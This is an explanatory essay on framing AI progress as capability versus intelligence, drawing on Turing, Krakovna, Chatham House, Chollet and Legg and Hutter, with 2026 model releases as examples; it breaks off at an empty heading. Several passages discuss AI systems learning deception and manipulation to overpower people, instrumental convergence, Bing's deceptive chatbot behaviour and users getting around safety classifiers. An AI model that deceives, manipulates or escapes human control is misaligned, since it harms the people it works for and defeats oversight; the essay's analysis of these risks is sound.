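# Capability or intelligence: two ways of framing AI progress, and their effects on evaluation and policy

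## Two questions about the same machine

People commonly describe progress in artificial intelligence (AI) in two ways. The capability framing describes it by the tasks that AI systems can do under stated conditions, such as repairing a certain kind of software fault in a certain share of attempts. The intelligence framing describes it by a general property of the systems, such as how intelligent they are or how close they have come to human level. Most people who write about AI use both, often on the same page. The choice still has practical effects, because test designers, forecasters and legislators all have to start from some description of AI.

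The AI company Anthropic has described Claude Fable 5.2, which it released in November 2026, both by what the system has done and by its test scores. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists work from the weeks before release. The system produced original designs for three electronic devices, all of which worked, and settled two open questions about black holes. It also formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, writing it out so that a computer can check every step. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, adds a table of test scores, including 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which consists of real freelance projects, and 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, a programming test.

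That product page also introduces the model as the "next generation of intelligence". In *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gives it 65 points on an Intelligence Index, the highest of 74 models. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the entrepreneurship professor Ethan Mollick (2026) asked whether the model amounts to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and answered "almost". He defined AGI as an AI that matches most human experts at most of the intellectual work a person can do on a computer. OpenAI mixes the two styles as Anthropic does. In *GPT-6 Astra*, it called its model the most intelligent in the world and then listed scores, including 98% on one tier of a mathematics test.

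The two descriptions lead to different tests. Cognition, the company behind FrontierCode 2.0, started from a particular kind of task. The test has 132 jobs in real open-source software projects, each judged by whether the project's maintainer would accept the system's change (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A good score is evidence about that kind of work. Mollick wanted to test generality, so he chose very different jobs. He asked Fable 5.2 to turn a tiny USB keyboard into a game console, plan a business that would earn $20,000 a year for twenty minutes of his time a month, and rebuild a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The games worked on the first try. The business plan would have impressed him if it had come from a team of MBA students, but he stopped before finding out whether the model could run the business. The course was accurate, but its first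 version was joyless. Mollick calls this mixture "Jagged AGI", though another judge could give the gaps more weight and reject the term.

The two framings also lead to different rules. Anthropic restricts Fable 5.2 in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry because it judges the model's abilities there advanced enough for someone to misuse them to carry out wide-reaching cyberattacks or build bioweapons. When the safeguards flag a question in these areas, a less capable model often answers it instead. Anthropic also offers Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with looser safeguards, to organizations that apply and qualify. A rule covering every model above some level of intelligence would treat Fable and Mythos alike, while a rule based on what a user can get the system to do would treat them differently.

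The descriptions overlap. Artificial Analysis itself calls its Intelligence Index a measure of capabilities. The index combines nine tests, giving equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and a general category. When the current version came out in October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first with 58 points and GPT-6 Astra second with 57. Opus led on only three of the nine tests, and five other models led on the other six. Astra beat Opus on research-level physics, 72% to 61%, while Opus beat Astra on a broad exam of reasoning and knowledge, 68% to 64%. Each of those two tests carries a tenth of the total weight. Moving the exam's weight to the physics test would shift the gap between the two models by about a point and a half in Astra's favor, roughly enough to reverse their order.

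### Turing's replacement

The best-known attempt to replace one question with the other predates the term "artificial intelligence". In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) began with the question "Can machines think?" Answering it would require definitions of "machine" and "think", and if those followed ordinary usage, the question would have to be settled by an opinion survey, which he thought absurd. He proposed a game instead. An interrogator puts written questions to a man and a woman, both out of sight, and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's part. The new question is whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before, which anyone can check by counting the wrong answers.

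The exchange let Turing avoid disputes about appearance and consciousness as well as about words. Because the answers are typed, the machine's looks and voice don't matter. Turing agreed that there was a mystery about consciousness, but did not think anyone had to solve it first. He also recognised that a machine might fail the game because what it did, though it deserved to be called thinking, was very different from what a person does. He called this objection "a very strong one" and replied only that it need not trouble anyone if some machine did play well. Success in the game therefore counts for more than failure. Turing thought the original question of whether machines can think was "too meaningless to deserve discussion", but conceded that he could not altogether abandon it, since people would disagree about whether the substitution was fair. The game is also a very broad test. His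 sample questions ask for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move, because he wanted a method that could bring in almost any field of human endeavour. The game combines the observable outcome that the capability framing requires with the breadth that people usually have in mind when they talk about intelligence.

### Models, agents and tests

In current usage, a *model* is a program that gets its abilities from training on data rather than from rules written by hand, as in an older kind of program. Large language models, the kind behind today's chatbots, learn by predicting the next word in a passage of text. On its own, Fable 5.2 only takes in text and images and puts out text. To do anything more, it needs a *harness*, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a way to act. Artificial Analysis has its own harness, Stirrup, which for the physics questions provides an isolated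 space with no internet connection where the model can write and run code. An *AI agent* is a model in a harness that works toward a goal over many steps, using the result of each step to choose the next. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.2 can work on an engineering job for days and direct more than a thousand subordinate agents.

The harness can change the result of a test. When the Remote Labor Index came out, the best system completed 2.5% of the projects to the required standard. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* records later scores of 4.17% for Claude Opus 4.6 in a harness called Claude Cowork, 8.3% for Opus 4.8, and 15.8% for Fable 5. The last two also ran with a stronger harness, so the published figures do not show how much of the improvement came from the models and how much from the harness.

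A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which lets people compare systems. The rule matters as much as the tasks. On FrontierCode 2.0, an attempt that fails any essential check gets zero, however good the rest of it is. Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 research tasks, also gives credit only when the work passes every check, so a nearly finished analysis scores the same as no analysis. Cognition keeps its tasks private because a model trained on them could score well from memory. Scores also depend on how much effort a model spends on a problem, which developers let users choose. Claude Opus 5.5 gets 35 on the Intelligence Index at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, at about ten times the cost per task.

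A *capability evaluation* is the wider exercise of finding out what a system can do, rather than what it did on one occasion. Evaluators may run several benchmarks, ask experts to set problems, or try different harnesses to get the best from a model. They also have to decide what they are evaluating. This was difficult with Anthropic's earlier Fable 5, because automatic filters, known as classifiers, stood between the user and the model. The Batch's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that a score without the filters describes a version the public cannot use, while a score with them describes a system Anthropic can retune at any time. Both measurements are legitimate. The first is closer to what the model could do for someone who got around the filters, and the second is closer to what a paying customer gets.

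*AGI* loosely means AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, and *superintelligence* means AI that far exceeds them. Neither has an agreed definition. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* traces the popularity of "AGI" to researchers in the late 1990s and early 2000s who thought that their colleagues had grown too fond of single tasks such as chess. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That is a much taller order than Mollick's version, which leaves out physical work and dealing with other people, and with them, as he says, most actual jobs. A model could meet his definition and fall well short of the charter's. (There are also formal definitions of intelligence, with mathematics behind them, but announcements and news reports seldom use them.)

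Part of the confusion comes from treating two scales as one. Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* separates generality, the range of things a system can attempt, from how well the system does them. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. If generality is enough for AGI, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, can say that it arrived years ago, with language models. Many others now use "AGI" to mean something closer to superintelligence. So when OpenAI's president told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era" at the launch of GPT-6 Astra (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026), his listeners could take him to mean very different things.

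### What a framing is for

People describe AI systems for at least three purposes: to understand how a system works, to forecast what later systems will do, and to govern how AI systems are developed and used. A framing that serves one of these purposes well can serve another badly.

Understanding a system means knowing why it succeeds at some tasks and fails at others, and which abilities will carry over to untried tasks. Test scores supply the facts to explain. On the broad exam in the Intelligence Index, Claude Opus 5.5 answers 78% of the reasoning questions and 58% of the knowledge questions, a gap that the overall score of 68% doesn't show. Explaining such facts may require a more general idea. Musser reports Agüera y Arcas's proposal that predicting text well demands so much knowledge of the world that a system which masters language gains an open-ended range of other abilities. People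 differ in this respect, since someone who loses language through brain damage may still do mathematics and play chess. If Agüera y Arcas is right about the models, his proposal would help explain why they can do things that nobody directly trained them to do, information that no single test score provides.

A forecast needs to be a statement that later events can settle. Turing made two forecasts in 1950. He expected that in about fifty years a computer with a storage capacity of about 10<sup>9</sup> binary digits would play the game so well that an average interrogator, after five minutes of questions, would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it correctly. He also expected that by the end of the century people would be able to speak of machines thinking without expecting contradiction. An experiment can settle the first forecast. The second is about how people use words, so checking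 it would require something like the survey he had rejected as a way to answer whether machines can think. But a forecast that is easy to check can still miss what people most want to know. Someone who correctly predicts next year's score on the Remote Labor Index has predicted the results on one set of freelance projects, but has not yet predicted anything about employment.

To apply a rule, companies and officials need a description that identifies which systems it covers. OpenAI's safety policy has a "critical" level for cybersecurity, which, in Axios' summary, means that a model can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to add safety tests after deciding that the model could reach that level. Some government strategies refer to AGI instead, and the computer scientist Melanie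 Mitchell told Scientific American that the choice of definition could change how such policies apply. Pei Wang, of Temple University, thought no single regulation could fit every definition.

The Intelligence Index shows that a measure useful for one purpose may be of little use for another. It gives buyers a quick comparison of 74 models and lets people following the industry see roughly who is ahead. But an official deciding whether Fable 5.2 needs special safeguards in biology would learn little from its score of 65, because none of the nine tests behind the score is devoted to cyberattacks or biological weapons.

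## The argument for asking about capabilities

An official who learns little from a model's overall score can instead ask what the model can do with a pathogen or a computer network. Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argued for this change in a short August 2023 post, *When discussing AI risks, talk about capabilities, not intelligence*. In her experience, the word "intelligence" often derailed public discussions of catastrophic risk. Some people took it to imply consciousness, some defined it differently from the speaker, and some dismissed the risk because nobody could define the word. She suggested "capabilities" or "competence" instead, with "super-competence" or "superhuman capabilities" in place of "superintelligence".

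Others had made similar complaints. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* (2020) preferred "prepotent AI" to "superintelligent AI". The researchers Andrew Critch and David Krueger use "prepotent" for AI that would transform the world at least as much as humanity has, in a way that people could not stop. The term describes an effect and leaves open how intelligent the system is. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, Garfinkel, a more skeptical researcher, thought that most of the classic arguments about catastrophic AI accidents relied on toy thought experiments and on fuzzy, abstract concepts such as general intelligence. Krakovna wanted the case for risk to get a fairer hearing, but if Garfinkel is right, plainer words might also make its weak points easier to see.

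### Five complaints about a word

Krakovna's first objection to the word "intelligence" is that it encourages anthropomorphism, because people link it with being human, alive or conscious, or with having emotions like ours. Someone who is sure that no computer is conscious may conclude that no computer could escape human control, although the argument for that danger does not depend on consciousness. She also objects to the word's associations with harmful beliefs and ideologies. She does not specify them, but the use of intelligence tests to argue for eugenics is an obvious example.

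Asking about capabilities also avoids the problem of shifting standards for intelligence. When an AI system does something impressive, people often reply that it lacks "true intelligence" or "real understanding". Krakovna's example was the "stochastic parrots" argument, which holds that language models string likely words together without grasping what they mean. Whether or not that argument is right about meaning, it does not rebut claims about what the systems can do.

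Krakovna also thought that the word "intelligence" draws attention to the wrong skills. People are more likely to associate it with being very good at math than with being very good at politics, but an AI system might need manipulation and deception to overpower people. One reader of the post emphasized technical skill instead, imagining a poet in Hiroshima in August 1945 whose unique insight into life was no protection against a weapon that physicists had made. The safeguards on Claude Fable 5.2 fit that reader's view, since they cover technical subjects. Krakovna is right that associating intelligence with math leaves out skill at deception, but technical skill can be dangerous too.

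The last complaint is that "intelligence" is too abstract. It can become a mythical ideal that no actual system meets, whereas "competence" leads people to ask what a system is competent at and how competent it is.

These complaints need different kinds of support. Logic alone shows that a system can do harm without being conscious. Whether the word "intelligence" misleads audiences is an empirical question, which an experimenter could test by giving two groups the same argument in different words. Krakovna offered her own experience of such conversations, which is weaker evidence than an experiment.

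She advised avoiding the word "intelligence" only in discussions of catastrophic risk. Many people who build advanced AI want to capture some aspect of intelligence or give a system real understanding of the world, and she thought it useful to investigate how far they have succeeded. CeSIA's *Intelligence*, a chapter in an online textbook from a French AI safety center, quotes her and applies the idea more widely. It adopts capabilities as the main framework for safety work, regulation and deployment decisions, though it too calls research on consciousness and the nature of intelligence valuable.

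### The argument in four steps

As Krakovna put it, the case for risk is that the world is on track to develop generally capable AI in the next few decades, and that such systems are likely to outcompete or overpower humans. She supported the first claim with the widening abilities of OpenAI's models from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and with scaling laws, which describe how models improve regularly as developers increase data, computing power and model size. She supported the second with the species that humans have driven extinct. Some animals may be more intelligent than people in certain respects, but people could use language and technology to reshape the environment.

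Neither part needs the word "intelligence". Her reasons for leaving it out can be set out as four claims:

1. The risks and benefits of an AI system depend on what it does.
2. "Intelligence" is ambiguous, and its associations mislead people.
3. Tests can settle claims about capabilities.
4. People who make decisions about AI lose nothing when they drop the word "intelligence".

Suppose that a model finds a flaw in a hospital's software and someone uses it to shut the hospital down. The patients suffer the same harm whether the model worked out the flaw or recognized it from its training data. CeSIA makes the same point by asking whether it matters if a system does dangerous tasks through learning, memorization or conscious thought. One of Krakovna's readers observed that a robot tiger would maul people just as effectively as a real one. These arguments are convincing about harm that has already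 happened. But the difference does matter for future attacks, because a model that has only memorized one flaw will not find a new one.

Some systems also do harm because they perform badly. A program that advises judges on bail can keep the wrong people in jail even if its capabilities are unremarkable. If risk depends on what systems do, it depends on their mistakes too. The word "capability" suits the dangers that worried Krakovna, which come from AI that is very good at things, better than it suits the dangers of a poor system in an important role.

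The word "intelligence" is ambiguous, so two people can disagree about which of two systems is more intelligent even when they agree on what each can do. Suppose one program studied a million examples of software repair and now fixes nine faults out of ten, while another studied ten examples and fixes six out of ten. If intelligence is measured by what a system can accomplish, the first program is more intelligent. But the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns experience and prior knowledge into skills, and by that definition the second is arguably more intelligent. A company that wants its software fixed can choose between them without deciding which definition is right. The same ambiguity can complicate disputes about rules for AI. *There is no iq for ai* traces many disagreements over AI strategy and regulation to an unstated belief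 that AI will reach predictable thresholds of intelligence.

Defining "intelligence" can remove the ambiguity, though. One of the definitions of general AI that Krakovna found useful was "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", from the researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. She described it as a definition about capabilities, but Legg and Hutter had offered it as a definition of intelligence, so at least one careful use of the word already means roughly what she wanted to say. Her stronger objection is to the word's associations, which may stay with listeners even after a speaker has defined it.

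A tester can work out how to check a claim that a model can repair a certain kind of fault in half of its attempts, but not a claim that it has "superhuman capabilities", one of Krakovna's replacements for "superintelligence". CeSIA proposes statements such as that a system outperforms 75% of skilled adults on 30% of cognitive tasks, and estimates that GPT-4 outperformed about half of skilled adults on perhaps 15–20% of them. Nobody can check such statements without a list of all cognitive tasks and a rule for counting them, such as whether writing a letter is one task or several, and a different list would give a different percentage. Replacing "intelligence" with "capability" does not make a claim testable unless the claim also names a task and a standard of success.

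Even then, failing a test may not show that a model lacks a capability, since it can fail at something it would manage with better tools or instructions. Looking back on a survey of her colleagues at DeepMind, Krakovna wrote that the field had made some progress on designing capability evaluations, but that it "remains to be seen" how well they measure the properties of interest.

The claim that decisions lose nothing is the most ambitious of the four, and it holds up well for products that already exist. The Center on Privacy and Technology at Georgetown Law has announced that it will stop using the terms "AI", "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning". Its staff will write that employers use software that its sellers say can label emotions from photographs and video, instead of writing that employers use AI to analyze workers' emotions. They will add that they do not know how the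 labeling works, because the sellers call it a trade secret. The new wording gives an official deciding whether to allow this software more information.

An official preparing for a model still in training, however, has no results to list, and even after the first tests there will be many tasks that nobody has tried. To say anything about how the model would do on those tasks, the official needs some view of how one ability relates to another. Krakovna, too, assumes such a view by using the phrase "generally capable".

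### Why not leave out the dangerous ones?

A reader of the post objected that if AI is a collection of capabilities, people will naturally ask why anyone would create a system that is highly capable at deception, when it seems safer not to. The reader answered that some ways of creating capabilities are open-ended and can produce deception by accident, through *instrumental convergence*, the tendency of very different goals to require the same intermediate steps, such as getting money or preventing interference. But the reader thought that by then the conversation is about something better described as intelligence.

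Krakovna agreed that talk of capabilities might lead people to think that the abilities are unrelated and that developers can choose among them. But she thought it was relatively easy to argue that deception is a side effect of building language models that are useful and good at modeling the world. She cited the deceptive and manipulative behavior users were already seeing from Microsoft's Bing chatbot. She added that people who expect to avoid deceptive systems, such as the AI researcher Yann LeCun, often reject instrumental convergence as well, so the word "intelligence" would be no more likely to persuade them.

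The Bing example is evidence that a company can get deceptive behavior without wanting it, but a chatbot that says deceptive things is not necessarily good at deceiving people. Another reader suggested chess as a better comparison. A program that learns to play chess well may learn to use feints without anyone adding deception as a separate feature, because misleading an opponent is part of good play. Someone else answered the question of why anyone would build the dangerous abilities by pointing out that several technology companies are openly trying to build AI that is highly capable at everything.

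Given these answers, developers probably cannot simply leave deception out of a model's capabilities, but it may not develop at the same time as the others. In her later remarks, Krakovna wrote that deception and manipulation so far seemed to lag a bit behind the abilities that make models useful for safety research, such as writing tests and criticizing other models' work, though she warned that this could change. A lag would matter because developers could use the helpful abilities to prepare for the harmful ones, and a single figure for intelligence would not show it.

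Another commenter wanted people to alternate between "capabilities", "intelligence", "cognitive ability", "general problem-solving ability" and similar phrases. If an argument makes sense to a listener in one phrasing but not in another, the listener has found a confusion to clear up. The commenter thought "cognitive" was especially important because it makes clearer why the relevant abilities so often come together. It also excludes capabilities such as the strength of a robot's arm, which are not what worries people about advanced AI.

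Krakovna's post gives part of an answer. She expected long-term planning, scientific research, modeling the world, manipulation and deception to develop together, for example as models grow, even though a system could have one without the others. So she could make the prediction without the word "cognitive". She did not give a reason for it. The word "cognitive" doesn't supply one either, but it suggests looking for one in whatever the abilities share. How much this matters is an empirical question. If abilities do rise together, a good result on one test is evidence about tasks nobody has tried, and a name for the common factor is useful. If they don't, evaluators may only be able to list the results of individual tests.

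*Sapience, understanding, and "AGI"* makes a stronger claim for one of the notions that Krakovna set aside. It argues that a system able to test and improve its own understanding could do so in almost any field. Such a system could also apply that ability to its own thinking and situation, and it would have some agency, at least in pursuing better understanding. An AGI with only some of these abilities might be harder to build than one with all of them. "Real understanding" would then be a warning sign, even though understanding does no damage by itself. The essay also acknowledges that language models use concepts remarkably well without a humanlike process of this kind.

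But this view can be restated in terms of capabilities. An evaluator could give a system an unfamiliar subject and see whether it notices and corrects its own mistakes, then repeat the test in several unrelated subjects. The official preparing for an unfinished model still needs the hypothesis that such an ability would bring others with it, but neither the test nor the hypothesis requires the word "understanding".

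### The same doubt, the opposite advice

People who doubt the word "intelligence" do not all reach Krakovna's conclusions. Chatham House, a policy institute in London, opened a 2023 chapter on AI policy with the sentence "Artificial intelligence is not actually intelligent." It objected to the usual definition in policy documents, that AI can do tasks that ordinarily require human intelligence. It argued that this definition stretches policy to cover technologies that may never exist and encourages governments to treat AI as a new electricity. One national strategy proposed writing a requirement for AI into other publicly funded investments. Under this proposal, a project with AI would take priority over one without.

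Chatham House wanted officials to expect less of AI. Computers had beaten people at chess and Go and could design new proteins, but these successes in digital environments did not prove that AI would work in the physical world or where safety was at stake. Large language models made unpredictable errors, driverless cars were still not in wide use after hundreds of billions of dollars of investment, and well-known medical programs had brought meager gains. Its chapter attributed such failures to missing parts of human intelligence, including the ability to deal with ambiguity, understand how concepts relate and tell truth from untruth.

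The chapter advised officials to weigh AI's failures more heavily than its successes. A proposed use is worth exploring if, as far as officials know, it would not increase harm. If there is evidence that it would increase the risks to some groups, officials should study it further before any real-world trial. The chapter also cautioned against offsetting harms with benefits, because a more efficient fraud department does not make up for a false accusation.

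Krakovna had the same doubt about the word, and she was worried that AI would become capable enough to overpower humanity. The disagreement turns on what follows if AI is not really intelligent. Chatham House took the missing intelligence as a reason to expect more failures, and suggested that some of AI's "growing pains" might be inherent limitations. For Krakovna nothing follows, because a system may do a thing without having whatever people mean by real understanding. Progress since 2023 has favored her on this point. Someone may still deny that Claude Fable 5.2 understands Fermat's Last Theorem, but that denial would have been a poor guide to whether it could formalize the proof. (Chatham House did say that AI would someday succeed where it was struggling, and that nobody could tell where or when.)

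Much of the chapter's practical advice does not depend on its opening sentence. An official who is considering fraud-detection software needs to know what it does, including how many innocent people it will accuse and who they are likely to be. Chatham House also listed questions to ask whenever AI comes up in policy, such as who built the system, whether they built it for this purpose, and whether it is in use or only a concept. Krakovna could have endorsed all of them. A government could restrict a bad bail program today and also prepare for much more capable systems. These aims conflict only when officials assume that future products will fail as current ones do, and so put off preparing for better ones.

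### Capability as a sales pitch

The word "capability" has associations of its own. In *A natural language interface for everyday life*, Zhang, Blodgett and Markl (2026) examined how OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta describe their models, using critical discourse analysis, the study of how language supports relations of power. They collected as much material as they could by following links from each model's home page to technical reports, news releases and blog posts, and concentrated on models from 2024 and 2025. Each researcher read a separate part of the material and wrote memos, and the three worked out an interpretation together in weekly meetings. They deliberately did not assess whether the companies' claims were true.

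Zhang and colleagues found long lists of capabilities that have little in common. A page about ChatGPT suggested asking it to find a yoga mat that won't slip and to explain nostalgia to a kindergartener. Meta reported on six "capabilities" of its Llama 3 model: English, reasoning, coding, Hindi, Spanish and Portuguese. "Planning" could mean planning a date night, a month of meals or a marketing calendar. Zhang and colleagues compare this with how employers and education reformers talk about skills. They treat a worker as a bundle of skills, such as listening, Photoshop and French, that the worker carries from job to job. AI companies now offer similar bundles for rent. Activities that depend on particular people and relationships, such as teaching or caring for someone, begin to look like interchangeable products. Zhang and colleagues argue that this helps to justify lower wages and layoffs,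 whether or not the models can do what the companies say.

They also argue that when companies put very different benchmarks into one table, the benchmarks look like measurements of the same kind of thing. One table might include, for example, an exam at the edge of human knowledge, a test of writing correct code and OpenAI's private set of "economically important tasks". Companies often describe GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, as "PhD-level", but answering exam questions is a small part of earning a PhD.

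Zhang and colleagues, three critics of the industry, interpret companies' promotional pages. They acknowledge that they chose material meant to sell, that academic papers and policy documents may be more nuanced, and that their focus is Western and mainly American. They did not study the people who read the pages. Their quotations are good evidence of how the companies write, but their claims about wages and layoffs rest on earlier social theory. They also did not examine how any particular benchmark is scored, so their article gives no reason to think that a test of software repair measures that skill badly.

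Krakovna hoped that "competence" would push people toward specifics, but in marketing "planning" can be as vague as "intelligence". This counts against the idea that "capability" is a neutral word. AI companies also use the two vocabularies together. OpenAI advertised GPT-5 as putting "expert-level intelligence in everyone's hands", and on the same page gave poetry and help with understanding cancer risk as example uses.

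A test with a definite task and standard avoids that vagueness, but somebody still has to choose which part of an activity to test. An evaluation of an AI tutor might compare pupils' exam results and leave out whether anyone at school knows them well. A school board that bought the tutor because of those results would be deciding what teaching is for, perhaps without noticing. The objection has less force against tests for dangerous abilities. An evaluator who asks whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon is not presenting weapon-making as a product, and the answer matters to people who would never buy the model. Better tests would not satisfy Zhang and colleagues, who want critics to challenge the habit of dividing social life into skills and capabilities, and to support people organizing to change their working conditions.

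## Intelligence made measurable

Critics of the word "intelligence" mainly object that it is vague. The best reply is a definition precise enough to make intelligence measurable, and researchers have offered several. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter add up an agent's success across every environment a computer could simulate. François Chollet measures how efficiently a system learns. Other researchers compare AI systems with people, one ability at a time.

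### A sum over all environments

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) started from definitions of intelligence by psychologists and AI researchers. Most of these described an individual pursuing goals in surroundings it does not fully know. They condensed the definitions into the one Krakovna liked, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and then expressed it mathematically.

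An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a program or a person pressing buttons. An environment responds to each action with an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. In one example, the agent repeatedly guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, sees the result, and gets a reward if the guess was right. With fair coins, the best plan is to guess one every time, which is right half the time. If the coins are heavily biased, a good agent notices after a while and changes its guess. The agent doesn't have to be told the goal, because it can discover what brings rewards.

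The agent's universal intelligence is then:

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its score.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. μ is any one of them.
- V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup> is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
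- 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.
- Σ means that the weighted rewards from all the environments are added together.

K is known as Kolmogorov complexity. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. A long random string has high complexity because there is usually no program much shorter than the string that can print it.

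The weights are necessary because there are infinitely many environments, and an infinite sum cannot count them all equally. Legg and Hutter gave simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence. Ordinary intelligence tests rely on it too. People answer 10 when asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

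The definition gives sensible results in some easy cases. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score, because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many and Deep Blue is useless in the rest. A crude program scores higher by keeping a table of which actions have led to rewards. AIXI gets the top score. It is a theoretical agent that always takes the action with the highest expected reward, and no computer could run it.

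An example with only three environments shows how the sum works and where it is fragile. A specialist earns the full reward in environment A and nothing elsewhere, while a generalist earns half the reward in all three. The complexity of each environment depends on the programming language used to describe it, so the table covers two languages.

| Environment | Complexity and weight, first language | Complexity and weight, second language | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
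|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 bit, 0.5 | 3 bits, 0.125 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 2 bits, 0.25 | 2 bits, 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | 3 bits, 0.125 | 1 bit, 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| **Specialist's score** | 0.5 | 0.125 | | |
| **Generalist's score** | 0.4375 | 0.4375 | | |

In the first language, the specialist outscores the generalist, 0.5 to 0.4375, so the formula does not always favor breadth. In the second, the generalist outscores the specialist, 0.4375 to 0.125, although neither agent has changed.

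Switching languages changes K by no more than a fixed number of bits, because any general-purpose language can imitate any other with a translating program. Mathematicians often treat the choice of language as harmless for this reason. But K is an exponent here, so if translation takes up to 10 bits in either direction, an environment's weight can rise or fall by a factor of up to 1,024. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that a different language could change the order of agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines, as long as the languages were simple.

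In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that a perverse choice of language can push AIXI's score arbitrarily close to the minimum, and that another can push the score of any computable way of acting arbitrarily close to the maximum. One of their constructions puts a large weight on an environment that gives no further reward once an agent departs from a prescribed course of action. They concluded that the score is entirely subjective unless somebody finds a natural choice of language, which no attempt had yet done. These are worst cases, which nobody would choose by accident. Still, Legg and Hutter had hoped to base intelligence on computation alone, without anyone's opinion of what matters, and the choice of language reintroduces opinion.

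Even a sensible language leaves another problem. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but the score depends almost entirely on the rest. A hundred bits is about enough to store a dozen letters of text. A hospital is far more complicated, so an agent's performance there would hardly affect its score.

Legg and Hutter offered a definition of intelligence rather than a test, since no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity (K) in general. They suggested that testers could approximate the score by trying the agent in randomly generated environments. Legg and Veness took up the problem in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) and noted that building a practical test was not straightforward.

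### Learning a skill and having one

A program can also do well because its makers prepared it thoroughly. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that developers can give a program as much skill as they like on a given task by using unlimited built-in knowledge or training data, yet the program may be no better at anything new. He therefore defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, accounting for a system's *priors* (what it knows about a task at the start), its *experience* (the new and relevant information it receives in practice) and the *generalization difficulty* (how far the test differs from the practice).

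Chollet, too, measures priors and generalization difficulty by program length. Suppose the shortest program that solves a task well is 100 bits long. If a system already contains enough of the answer that it needs only 40 more bits, its priors cover 60% of the solution. If the shortest program that solves every practice problem needs another 20 bits to handle the test, the generalization difficulty is 20%. When two systems reach the same skill, the one with weaker priors and less practice is more intelligent by this measure.

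One of Chollet's examples shows why practice can mislead. A program receives two points on a line, one at −0.75 labeled "false" and one at 0.15 labeled "true". The simplest rule is that positive numbers are true, but it fails on the next point, which is at −0.1 and labeled "true". A longer program that stores the old points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right. In his view, being ready for surprises requires a longer program, and a system that keeps only the simplest rule that worked in the past may discard what it will need later.

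Chollet also disagreed with Legg and Hutter about using a single scale for every possible mind. Human intelligence is broad but far from universal. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a small number of points on a map, but they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb when they have to find the longest one. He concluded that a measure needs a stated range of tasks, with values attached to them, and that for now the only range anyone can assess is the one that matters to people. So his measure also has weights, but he openly calls them subjective.

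Legg and Hutter's view of efficiency is closer to Chollet's than it first appears. They thought it wrong to judge intelligence by the computing power a system uses, since a rat that could think like a person would not be more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller. But in their measure, the rewards an agent misses while it is still learning lower its score, so a quick learner scores higher. Chollet is mainly concerned with this kind of efficiency, how efficiently a system learns from experience.

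Eric Drexler, a researcher who writes about the future of AI, thinks the word "intelligence" covers both learning and capability. In *Why intelligence isn't a thing*, he observes that people call children intelligent because of what they can learn and adults intelligent because of what they can do. The two normally go together in people, but a child may learn fast while having few skills, and an expert with a certain kind of amnesia may keep all her skills but learn nothing new. AI developers usually separate learning from capability by training a model, testing it, and then releasing a version that does not change with use.

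Drexler concludes from this that if developers control what a system learns and when, even very advanced AI could remain a collection of manageable tools rather than become a single self-improving being. That depends on developers keeping learning separate from doing tasks. An agent that writes notes to itself can learn during a job even though its underlying model stays the same, so anyone testing for learning has to decide whether those notes count.

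Chollet's definition leaves out things that people may want the word "intelligence" to cover. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all people intuitively mean by the word. Chollet wanted a definition that researchers could use to build a test, and he did not present his as the one true definition.

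### Games without instructions

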